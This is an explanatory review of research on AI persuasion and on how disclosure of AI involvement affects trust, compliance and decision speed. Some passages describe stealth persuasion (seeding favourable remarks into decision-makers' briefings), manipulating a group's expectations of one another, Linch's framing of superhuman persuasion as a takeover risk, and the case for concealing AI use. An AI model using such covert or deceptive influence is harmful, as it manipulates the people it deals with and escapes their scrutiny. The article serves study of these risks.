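# Suspicion of AI persuaders and its effect on how fast people decide

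## What is claimed about AI persuasion and the speed of decisions?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, today mostly large language models that converse in text, to change what people believe or do. Researchers mainly study it by paying people to talk with a chatbot and measuring how much their opinions change. These experiments rarely measure how persuasive AI affects the speed of decisions. A company, a ministry or a single buyer might decide sooner because the argument is strong, or later because they distrust its source.

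Suppose a supplier's AI agent, a program that can write, negotiate and send documents by itself, asks the board of a mid-sized manufacturer on a Monday to approve a three-year contract by Friday. The board is the *counterpart*, the person or institution whose agreement the persuader wants. *Decision latency* is the time from the request to the board's binding answer, whether yes or no. *Compliance* means doing what the agent asked, which here is signing the contract. Compliance is distinct from a change of opinion, because the directors may be convinced that the supplier is the best on the market and still not sign, or may sign unconvinced because the discount ends on Friday. It is also distinct from decision latency, since the board could decide very quickly by refusing on Monday afternoon.

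Now one director notices that the agent's letter answers objections nobody has raised yet, and starts to wonder what it leaves out. This is *suspicion*, the belief, held without proof, that a speaker may be hiding a motive or misleading the listener. Suppose the board then sends the contract to outside lawyers, asks for a second quote and puts off the vote for two weeks. That delay is *defensive slowing*, the extra time a counterpart spends thinking, checking or adding review because it suspects manipulation. Postponing the vote because the chair is ill also lengthens decision latency, but it is not defensive slowing, and nobody can tell the two apart from the dates alone.

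Much depends on what the directors know about the agent. *Identity disclosure* means telling them that the author is an AI. *Intent disclosure* means telling them that the author is trying to persuade them, and of what. *Forewarning* is notice of a persuasion attempt that arrives before the message. The directors also have their own *persuasion knowledge*, which is their beliefs about persuaders' motives and tactics and how to cope with them, formed over years of dealing with salespeople. The supplier might also use *stealth persuasion*, in which the target is not told of the attempt and is not meant to notice it, for instance by getting favourable remarks into the briefings that the directors read each morning.

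A suspicious director fears manipulation, and writers on AI disagree about whether manipulation counts as persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) treats influence as the broadest category and persuasion as one kind of it. It adds that the usual definitions rest on intention and belief, which do not apply easily to a language model. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, uses "persuasion" far more broadly, including lying, emotional pressure and the selective use of true facts, and excluding only unskilled threats and unskilled bribes.

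The choice of definition affects what one should expect about the speed of decisions. A persuader with good reasons loses little if the board takes a day to check them, because they will hold up. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that a persuader who finds a deal that suits both sides needs no trickery. A deceiver, however, needs the board to decide without checking. When the board reads the letter, it does not know which kind of persuader wrote it.

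### Why a strong persuader might shorten deliberation

In October 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Fox News reported that he did not elaborate. He did not mention time, so readers have to infer any link to the speed of decisions. Deliberation consists largely of raising doubts and answering them, so a persuader that answers every doubt immediately and well leaves less to deliberate about.

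Linch's essay ranks persuasive skill in tiers, from the median person to the median professional at their own job to the best humans at a particular form of persuasion, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy. Superhuman persuasion would mean doing meaningfully better than that top tier on several important dimensions. It would not require hypnosis or irresistible arguments. One technique Linch lists, changing what each member of a group expects the others to do, is directly relevant to boards and cabinets. Linch's example is a coup, where the belief that all the other generals support it can become self-fulfilling. Although Linch does not draw this conclusion, the same method could end a board's discussion early, because a director who thinks the vote is already settled has little reason to prolong the meeting. The essay is about AI takeover and the spread of false beliefs, and a note near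 its beginning says that Linch now considers superhuman persuasion somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have strong incentives to believe AI systems, whether or not those systems are eloquent. An organisation that treats its AI as an adversary becomes slower, and its competitors may overtake it. If a rival manufacturer lets its own software agree terms with a supplier's AI agent in an afternoon, directors who wait two weeks for an outside review know that the delay puts them at a disadvantage. They may be as suspicious as ever but unable to act on their suspicion without falling behind. An AI may also reach decision-makers through their allies, their constituents and the social media they read, so a colleague whom a director asks for a second opinion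 may have heard the same case from the same AI.

This reasoning is plausible where rivals exist and where trusting AI has worked well before. It is much weaker for a ministry that is the only issuer of a licence, since applicants cannot go elsewhere.

### Why skill might meet a closed door

People who doubt that AI persuasion will have such effects mostly start by questioning whether anybody is listening. Simon considers persuasiveness the easy part, getting someone's attention difficult, and changing a view they already hold harder still. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The conversation itself has become very cheap, but the total cost has fallen by only a quarter to a half.

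Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the laboratory results "easy-mode persuasion". Participants sign up for the experiment and pay attention to long, dense conversations. Their willingness to take part suggests that they do not hold their beliefs very strongly, and they trust the AI by default. Doorstep canvassers and campaign chatbots have none of these advantages. In one chatbot campaign before the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied.

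There is also an evolutionary argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* that brief contact with untrusted parties should not easily lead people to change their actions in important ways. The reasoning is presumably that strangers would have exploited people who were so easily swayed. The essay says prolonged contact can get around this defence. Friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than strangers do, and an AI that somebody talks to every day could gain similar influence without superhuman skill.

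Inattention and distrust affect decision time differently. A board that never opens the agent's letter gives no binding answer, so there is no decision time to measure, and a board that refuses on sight has decided quickly. Distrust slows a decision only when the counterpart still wants to consider the deal but distrusts the party offering it. Simon and Tadepalli mostly describe people who do not engage, so their arguments support a forecast of failed requests better than one of slow decisions.

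Some early evidence runs against the further claim that visible skill puts people on their guard. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino and a co-author, 2026), people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less than people who thought their partner was human, and the AI persuaded them more. Being open about the attempt to persuade does not seem to prevent persuasion either. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that one overtly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations and eight weeks of stealth persuasion by 0.034. However, the stealth chatbot argued only when the topic came up naturally, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of concealment.

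### How persuasive AI is now

Both forecasts assume something about how good the persuader is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is the most demanding test of that skill so far. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments in which persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 text conversations. They registered their plans in advance.

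Three of the experiments concerned opinions. Participants rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned each participant either a human persuader or one of several leading AI models, and participants did not learn which they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. A persuader's effect is the difference, in points on the scale, between its participants' final ratings and the control group's.

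The researchers sought strong human opponents for the AI. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

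| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the two experiments with laypeople and debaters, no individual human was more persuasive than the AI average. The best human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of humans.

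The experiment with coached debaters bears most closely on speed. In the earlier round, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To narrow this gap, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 returning debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They also throttled some of the AI models by delaying each reply for about 92 seconds and adjusting the instructions daily until the average length was close to the debaters' own. Coaching raised the debaters' effect by 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the unthrottled AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The throttled AI only tied with them, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

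Throttling the AI mainly limited how many facts it could present. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell more than their ratings of its warmth. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants' suspicion was a very poor indicator of falsehood in these conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

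Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given participants less opportunity to weigh its claims and argue back. A fluent agent could hurry a decision in this way. But a board sets its own timetable. If its staff check each claim before the vote, 37 claims take about three times as much work as 12, so the number of claims that persuades a volunteer in fifteen minutes could add days to a careful board's decision. The throttle changed message length and delay together, so the experiment does not show whether slower replies alone, or a length limit alone, would have removed the AI's lead.

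The fourth experiment measured compliance. Participants talked with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from the same fundraising firm, which had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who donated gave more.

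In an earlier essay for Forethought, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) objects that the paper overstates this result, because giving away a fraction of a pound may show little about real donations. Hackenburg and colleagues also call the stakes low. Linch gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have had outside the laboratory, and judges AI overall to be more persuasive than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional. The objection about small donations is strong for a three-year contract, because a board cannot approve a supplier on impulse, without consulting anyone, the way a person can give away 21 pence.

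The effects also faded. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 participants in the opinion experiments rated the proposals again. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a fresh £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. If persuasion wears off, a persuader has reason to seek a decision the same day, and the other party has reason to wait. It is unknown how long they would have to wait, because the researchers took no measurements between the day of the conversation and the follow-up months later.

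Hackenburg and colleagues consider whether AI persuasion might become less effective as people learn to recognise and dismiss machine-written arguments. They judge the evidence for this weak so far, citing research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Their own experiments cannot test the idea, because nobody told the participants that they might be facing an AI.

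All these results concern people's opinions and donations, not the time they take to decide. The design left participants almost no room to slow down defensively. Conversations ended after ten exchanges at most, the software closed any in which either side was silent for four minutes, and no participant could adjourn or bring in a lawyer. The closest sign of reluctance is when people chose to leave, which they could do after the second exchange. On average they stayed for 6.5 exchanges with the AI and 6.4 with the throttled AI, compared with 4.7 with the coached debaters. However, they were paid volunteers with no particular reason to be suspicious.

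## Does revealing AI involvement lower trust?

Participants in the Oxford persuasion experiments did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but in business people often find out. A sales manager may tell the board that ChatGPT drafted the offer, the board may guess, or a rival may point it out. Most research on such revelations examines cases where a person admits to using AI. Researchers usually measure trust, defined as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Trust is an attitude, so a fall in trust does not by itself mean that people refuse an offer or take longer to decide.

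### Thirteen experiments on admitting AI use

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In all 13, participants trusted people or organisations that disclosed using AI for a task less than those that did not. The tasks included routine emails, job application letters, tax refund estimates, advertisements and graphic design.

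*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a university press release, gives the size of three of the drops. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The release does not give the scores behind these percentages, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the drops. Glessmer (2025), an academic who blogs about university teaching, points out that students in the grading experiment also trusted the professor less for using AI than for using a teaching assistant. Delegating the grading therefore cannot fully explain the loss of trust.

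Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Trust also fell when participants already knew that AI was involved, which suggests that disclosure does more than inform people, and may also draw their attention to a practice they would otherwise not have questioned.

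In *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, an article for the Mexican business school EGADE, Schilke and Reimann report that the penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who view technology favourably and among those who believe AI is accurate. Familiarity with AI and frequent use of it did not reduce the penalty. A negotiator therefore cannot assume that directors who use ChatGPT every day will be more lenient.

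Trust fell the most when a third party exposed the AI use, for instance with a program that detects AI-written text. Observers can then fault the user both for using AI and for not disclosing it.

### Why an admission costs trust

Schilke and Reimann attribute the trust penalty to legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. People expect a professor to do the grading and a manager to write the letters. When someone admits to using AI, people learn that this expectation was wrong and become less sure what else that person might do. Three of the 13 experiments tested this explanation with different designs, and lower perceived legitimacy accounted for the loss of trust in all three.

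In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) divide legitimacy into three judgments: whether the conduct is typical, whether the person is committed to the job, and whether the person is authentic. They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse company and showed them a dismissal notice from the managing director to a co-worker. One group saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. The other group saw only a loading symbol. Participants then rated their trust in the director, for example by saying whether they would be comfortable giving him a critical task they could not monitor. Average trust was 2.38 with disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations.

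The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate judgment. The results fitted their prediction that AI use would make the director's conduct seem less typical, which would make him seem less committed and less authentic, and so lower trust. A further experiment produced the same pattern.

Participants were randomly assigned to see the disclosure, so the experiment shows that disclosure lowered trust and each of the three judgments. It does not establish the order in which these changed, as Schilke and Reimann acknowledge, because they measured the judgments without manipulating them. A participant who disliked the director might have rated him lower on everything at once. A dismissal notice is also an extreme case, since many people would find it callous to leave one to a chatbot but would not mind a chatbot drafting a price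 list. The participants were also judging a stranger, whereas a board may have ten years of experience with its supplier.

If legitimacy is the cause, the penalty should shrink or reverse where people consider disclosure proper. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports such a reversal among machine-learning experts, who rated research abstracts higher for trust and quality when a label disclosed that a language model had been involved. Many of these experts favoured disclosure on principle. A general dislike of AI would not produce this result. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that the effect has also been both positive and negative in advertising, but the experiments it reviews used only American, Dutch and British samples. The penalty may also fade as AI use becomes ordinary.

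### The person, the message and the AI

In studies of disclosure, "trust" often refers to quite different measures. Suppose a supplier's sales manager sends a customer's board a delivery schedule and mentions that ChatGPT prepared it. One director thinks less of the manager for taking a short cut with an important customer. She then checks the schedule against the supplier's past deliveries and finds it realistic, so she trusts the manager less but the schedule as much as before. Her opinion of ChatGPT, which she considers good with calendars and poor with contract law, has not changed either.

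Research on news shows a similar split. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study in which readers trusted articles less when they were labelled as AI-generated, although they rated them as accurate and fair. Other labels have reduced belief in the message itself. An article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school describes two experiments, published in 2022, with more than 4,000 participants. Labelling a news story as AI-generated lowered trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points whether the story was true or false, so readers were not getting better at spotting errors.

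*The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people. Disclosing at the outset that AI had written a message made it less credible, and people retained 17% less of its information, but the institution behind it kept its credibility. When the AI use came out only afterwards, people considered the institution much less trustworthy and less transparent. This supports the exposure penalty reported in *The transparency dilemma*, which studied a different kind of sender.

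Glessmer quotes Schilke and Reimann's finding that people trust a human who discloses AI use even less than an autonomous AI doing the same task. Distrust of algorithms cannot explain that gap. The 13 experiments are therefore a poor guide to how a board would react to an openly artificial negotiating agent. Directors may doubt such an agent's accuracy or loyalties, but they are unlikely to suspect it of shirking. They could still partly blame the company that deployed it, just as investors trusted firms less over AI-made advertisements.

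The effect on trust also depends on what the sender is trying to communicate. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) used hypothetical messages of apology and blame, and found that readers consider an AI-labelled message less informative about its sender's moral character. A sales manager's assurance of goodwill would lose value in this way, but a price or delivery date would not, because the board never relied on it as a sign of character.

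*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* comes closer to measuring compliance. Its 1,030 participants read advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The study measured intention rather than behavior, since no one had to book anything.

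### Suspicion without an admission

Before ChatGPT existed, *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) found that apparent AI authorship lowered trust in Airbnb hosts only when other hosts seemed to have written their own profiles. In one experiment, participants saw ten host profiles, all written by humans, but one group believed that an AI system had generated them. Both groups gave the hosts the same average trustworthiness, 66.64 on a scale from 0 to 100. In two further experiments, participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, and they mistrusted hosts whose profiles were labeled as AI-written or seemed to them to be.

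In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue live in a messaging app that offered some of them "smart replies", short answers suggested by software. The more a participant believed that the partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative the partner seemed, even after the researchers accounted for actual use. Actual use made partners seem more cooperative. Beliefs about use were only weakly related to the facts (a correlation of 0.22), so some people were judged less cooperative for help they had never used. The harm from suspicion is less certain than the benefit from actual use, since a participant may have suspected smart replies because the partner seemed cold.

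Hohenstein and colleagues also measured speed, which is rare in this literature. When smart replies were available, pairs sent 10.2% more messages per minute. The gain came from the people who had the tool, and their partners did not become significantly faster. The chat required no decision, so the study measured only messaging speed.

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) is the closest recent test of suspicion. The researchers asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter or feedback on a project. The researchers told some participants that Alex had written it alone, some that a chatbot had written all of it, and some that it could be either. They told the rest nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and trustworthiness,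 and the researchers combined these ratings into one standardised score.

Alex scored 0.39 as a known human author and −0.94 as a known AI user. When participants heard that it could be either, the score was 0.13. When nobody mentioned AI, it was 0.43, which is statistically indistinguishable from the score for a human author. Zhu and Molnar treat the uncertain score as a weighted average of the two certain ones, and from it they calculate how likely participants thought it was that a chatbot had written the email:

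*p* = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.19

Even after a prompt, participants behaved as if there were only about a one-in-five chance that a message was AI-generated. Yet 46% of them had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. A University of Michigan article reports two such experiments, with more than 1,300 people in total, and concludes that most people never consider that a personal message could be AI-generated.

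Suspicion therefore lowers trust, but ordinary readers rarely become suspicious unless something prompts them. Expert readers may need less prompting. When the machine-learning specialists in *LLM or Human?* did not know who had written an abstract, they shifted their attention from its scientific merit to robotic phrasing and words such as "delve". A procurement team that read offers this way would slow down out of suspicion, and a plain disclosure at the top of the document might prevent this.

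### Ratings and real money

Most of these participants were judging imaginary people, so giving a fictional professor a low rating had no consequences for them. Someone might complain about a designer's use of AI and still hire the designer, so an 18% drop in rated trust does not imply an 18% drop in signed contracts.

People also act on this disapproval. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first paid people to count small pictures in five grids, in some cases with the option of looking up an AI's answer. They then gave 40 pence each to 491 other people, a representative British sample, who could keep the money or spend some of it to destroy the first group's £1 bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed 5 pence and gained the spender nothing. Each person made 13 choices, and the researchers carried out one of them, picked at random.

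| Grids solved with AI | Bonus destroyed when AI use was observed | Bonus destroyed when AI use was self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants punished the targets even though every target had solved all the grids correctly. They destroyed slightly more of a target's bonus when the target claimed to have used no AI than when the researchers had observed this, which suggests that participants did not fully believe the claim. Targets who admitted relying on AI for everything lost slightly less than those whom the researchers had observed doing so.

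The experiment answers the objection that disapproval costs nothing, but it does not measure trust. Participants may have resented someone earning a bonus without effort, and a board has no such reason to resent a supplier who writes letters quickly. The sums were also tiny.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured trust with real money, but did not tell readers which writers had used AI. The 802 readers received 20 pence for each of four political paragraphs. They could send any part of it to the paragraph's writer, who would receive three times that amount and could return some. Readers trusted writers who had used AI more, sending them an average of 1.56 pence extra. The difference was 2.49 pence where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and 0.58 pence where it had changed this little.

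### Disclosing, hiding and being caught

Neither of the experiments with money involved a negotiation, so applying their results to negotiators is inference. If a sales manager disclosed AI use, the board would probably trust her somewhat less, however she worded it. She could limit the loss of trust by relying on terms the board can verify, because disclosure lowers trust in her character more than trust in her figures. Lower trust need not make her less persuasive, since labelling messages as AI-written has generally not weakened their effect on opinion. It could still slow the board's decision. Schilke and Reimann cite earlier research in which people who trust less spend more on monitoring and hesitate to collaborate, although their own experiments tested neither.

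Managers may be tempted to hide their AI use because most readers will not suspect it and the polished text may earn them extra trust. Many workers also seem to prefer not to disclose theirs. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 30% of the workers asked wanted information about their reliance on AI left out of their feedback.

Whether it is better to hide AI involvement depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does. Hiding then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. The chance may well be that low for a single deal. But if each deal carries a 10% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure in ten deals is about 65%. Suppliers who want a long relationship therefore have more reason to disclose than those who want a single sale. Schilke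 and Reimann, in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), also suggest that disclosure may be the better policy in the end.

Being caught concealing AI use is the worst outcome for trust and probably for speed. If the board learns during the talks that the manager hid her use of AI, it has reason to recheck everything it accepted on her word, including points it had considered settled. If it learns after signing, the decision can no longer be delayed, but the loss of trust will affect the next contract.

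## Does knowing the speaker is an AI make people less likely to comply?

To learn whether people comply less when they know the speaker is an AI, researchers have to record whether people buy, repay a debt or cooperate in a game played for money, instead of relying on trust ratings. The findings conflict. In some experiments compliance falls sharply once people know, in others it doesn't measurably change, and a few suggest that people resist a machine less than they resist a person. However, several of the experiments that found no difference measured opinions rather than compliance.

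### Lost sales and lower cooperation

The largest drop in compliance comes from telephone sales. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive a highly structured sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. By these figures, the disclosed chatbot sold slightly less than an inexperienced worker, although it was as competent as before.

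Disclosure also made the calls much shorter. Customers were curt with the chatbot and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. They probably decided faster as well as complying less, since an early refusal is a quick decision. The calls may also have been shorter partly because customers who declined had no purchase to confirm.

This result is now mainly of historical interest. The experiment predates ChatGPT by about three years, so few of the customers had probably used capable conversational AI before. Those with prior experience of AI reacted less negatively to the disclosure. The loss was also smaller when the disclosure came late.

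Another experiment from the same year used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with a human or a bot running a learning algorithm called S++. The experimenters told about half of the players the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite. Players cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, so the bots were slightly better at sustaining cooperation. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which was more than the bots' advantage.

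The label made no significant difference in the first round. A gap appeared in the second and third rounds, whatever the partner had done so far, and remained at the end despite many rounds of good behaviour. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 players that people seem to do better when they treat the bot as a human, but these players behaved much like those who had received no advice.

In Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 2,905 people played five games for money. ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of the other player, a real person who kept the earnings. Many participants had to state what they would do if the other player decided personally and what they would do if ChatGPT decided.

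| Choice | When a human decided for the other side | When ChatGPT decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned to a player who had trusted them (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most common option when both gain by matching | 69% | 60% |
| Share offered to the other player (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |
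| Lowest offer they would accept (out of 10) | 4.12 | 4.17 |

Every difference points towards less generosity or less trust, although the last is tiny. Some of this caution cost the players money. In the stag hunt, each player earned 8 units if both cooperated, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 5. ChatGPT always cooperated, so the 30% who defected against it gave up 3 units each. Earlier use of ChatGPT did not significantly reduce these losses, so familiarity may not remove them. Letting the other player first adjust ChatGPT to their own preferences did not reduce them either.

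Asking people for both choices side by side may have exaggerated the gap, because it encouraged them to treat the two cases differently. The experiment also used an early version of ChatGPT. Still, it supports the previous section's finding that people rarely act on the mere possibility that they are dealing with an AI. Participants who did not know whether a human or an AI was deciding behaved as they did towards humans in every game, even though they expected others to hand over decisions fairly often.

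Dvorak and colleagues also report that participants who spent longer on the experiment lost more when playing against AI. Distrustful people may have thought longer about their choices, or people who found the games confusing may have been both slower and worse at them. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

The penalty also depends on how the AI behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 participants played a prisoner's dilemma in which they exchanged messages with their partner before each choice and knew whether it was a machine. One kind of agent pursued only its own gain, another always cooperated, and a third, which the researchers call fair, balanced its own gain against the joint gain and slightly favoured itself. People cooperated with the fair agent about as often as with other humans, but significantly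 less with the other two. An AI that always cooperates evidently tempts some people to take advantage of it, so a supplier who wants people to cooperate with an AI they know is a machine should probably not design it to always give way.

Even so, participants broke their promises to cooperate more often with machines, including the fair one, than with humans. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines a Chinese online lender that phones customers who are late with their payments. The lender randomly assigned some debts to human callers throughout and others to AI callers for the first days, then to humans. On the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower when the caller was an AI, and the share who paid the same day was 18 points lower. Borrowers who promised an AI that they would pay were also less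 likely to keep their word. Calls with the AI were 31 seconds shorter on average.

By the fifth day of delinquency, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers. Humans took over on the sixth day, and the gap shrank to 2 points by day ten and 0.8 points by day thirty, so most of the money that the AI failed to collect came in late. Suspicion of the AI may not explain this delay. The lender varied who made the call, not what borrowers knew about the caller, and the AI, which the company was still upgrading in 2021, may have been worse at collecting debts.

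### Arguments that persuade under any label

Written arguments seem to stay about as persuasive when readers learn that an AI wrote them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed each of 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies that are not widely debated, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. They told readers that the message came from an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or named no author. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers edited them only to correct factual errors, according to *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

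On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label changed this shift by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and by −1.04 points compared with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Of the readers who saw a label, 92.0% believed it. The labels did not significantly change how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

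These intervals rule out anything close to the collapse in telephone sales, but not a modest penalty. A loss of 2.89 points against a human expert would be almost a third of the average effect. Among readers who believed their label, the AI trailed the human expert by 1.82 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Older readers reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues note that calling the model an "expert" may have helped it, and that the results reflect how Americans saw AI in 2024.

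Conversations gave a similar result. In Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people each described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held, then discussed it with GPT-4o, which used facts to try to talk them out of it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups.

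People told that their partner was an "expert" were not told outright that it was human. Judging by their comments at the end, 45% of them clearly thought so, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who detected the AI did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuaded people and that it hardly mattered who presented them. A plain AI notice made no measurable difference either in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people who used a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them.

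*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used much the same method and found the opposite. Participants debated COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot that the researchers presented either as an AI or as a person, such as a journalist in training. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points under the AI label and by almost twice as much under the human label. Participants considered the chatbot less neutral and more threatening to their freedom when it was labeled an AI, but they did not clearly argue back more.

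Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about who is speaking when the subject is their own health, and that people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study. However, they excluded 87 people in the human condition who doubted that they were talking to a human, and applied no equivalent filter to the AI condition. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but they may have been more sceptical by temperament, in which case removing them would make the human label look stronger. In another experiment, described by one of its researchers in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, people changed their beliefs more when they thought the source was a human expert, but thinking it was ChatGPT made no difference.

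Across the wider literature, the average difference is small. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with almost 54,000 participants. AI and human communicators did not differ in their influence on attitudes or behaviour, but AI had less influence on what people said they intended to do. Stated intentions may therefore be a poor guide to whether people will sign a contract. The experiments on telephone sales and poor offers also suggest that large effects in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

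### When people go easier on a machine

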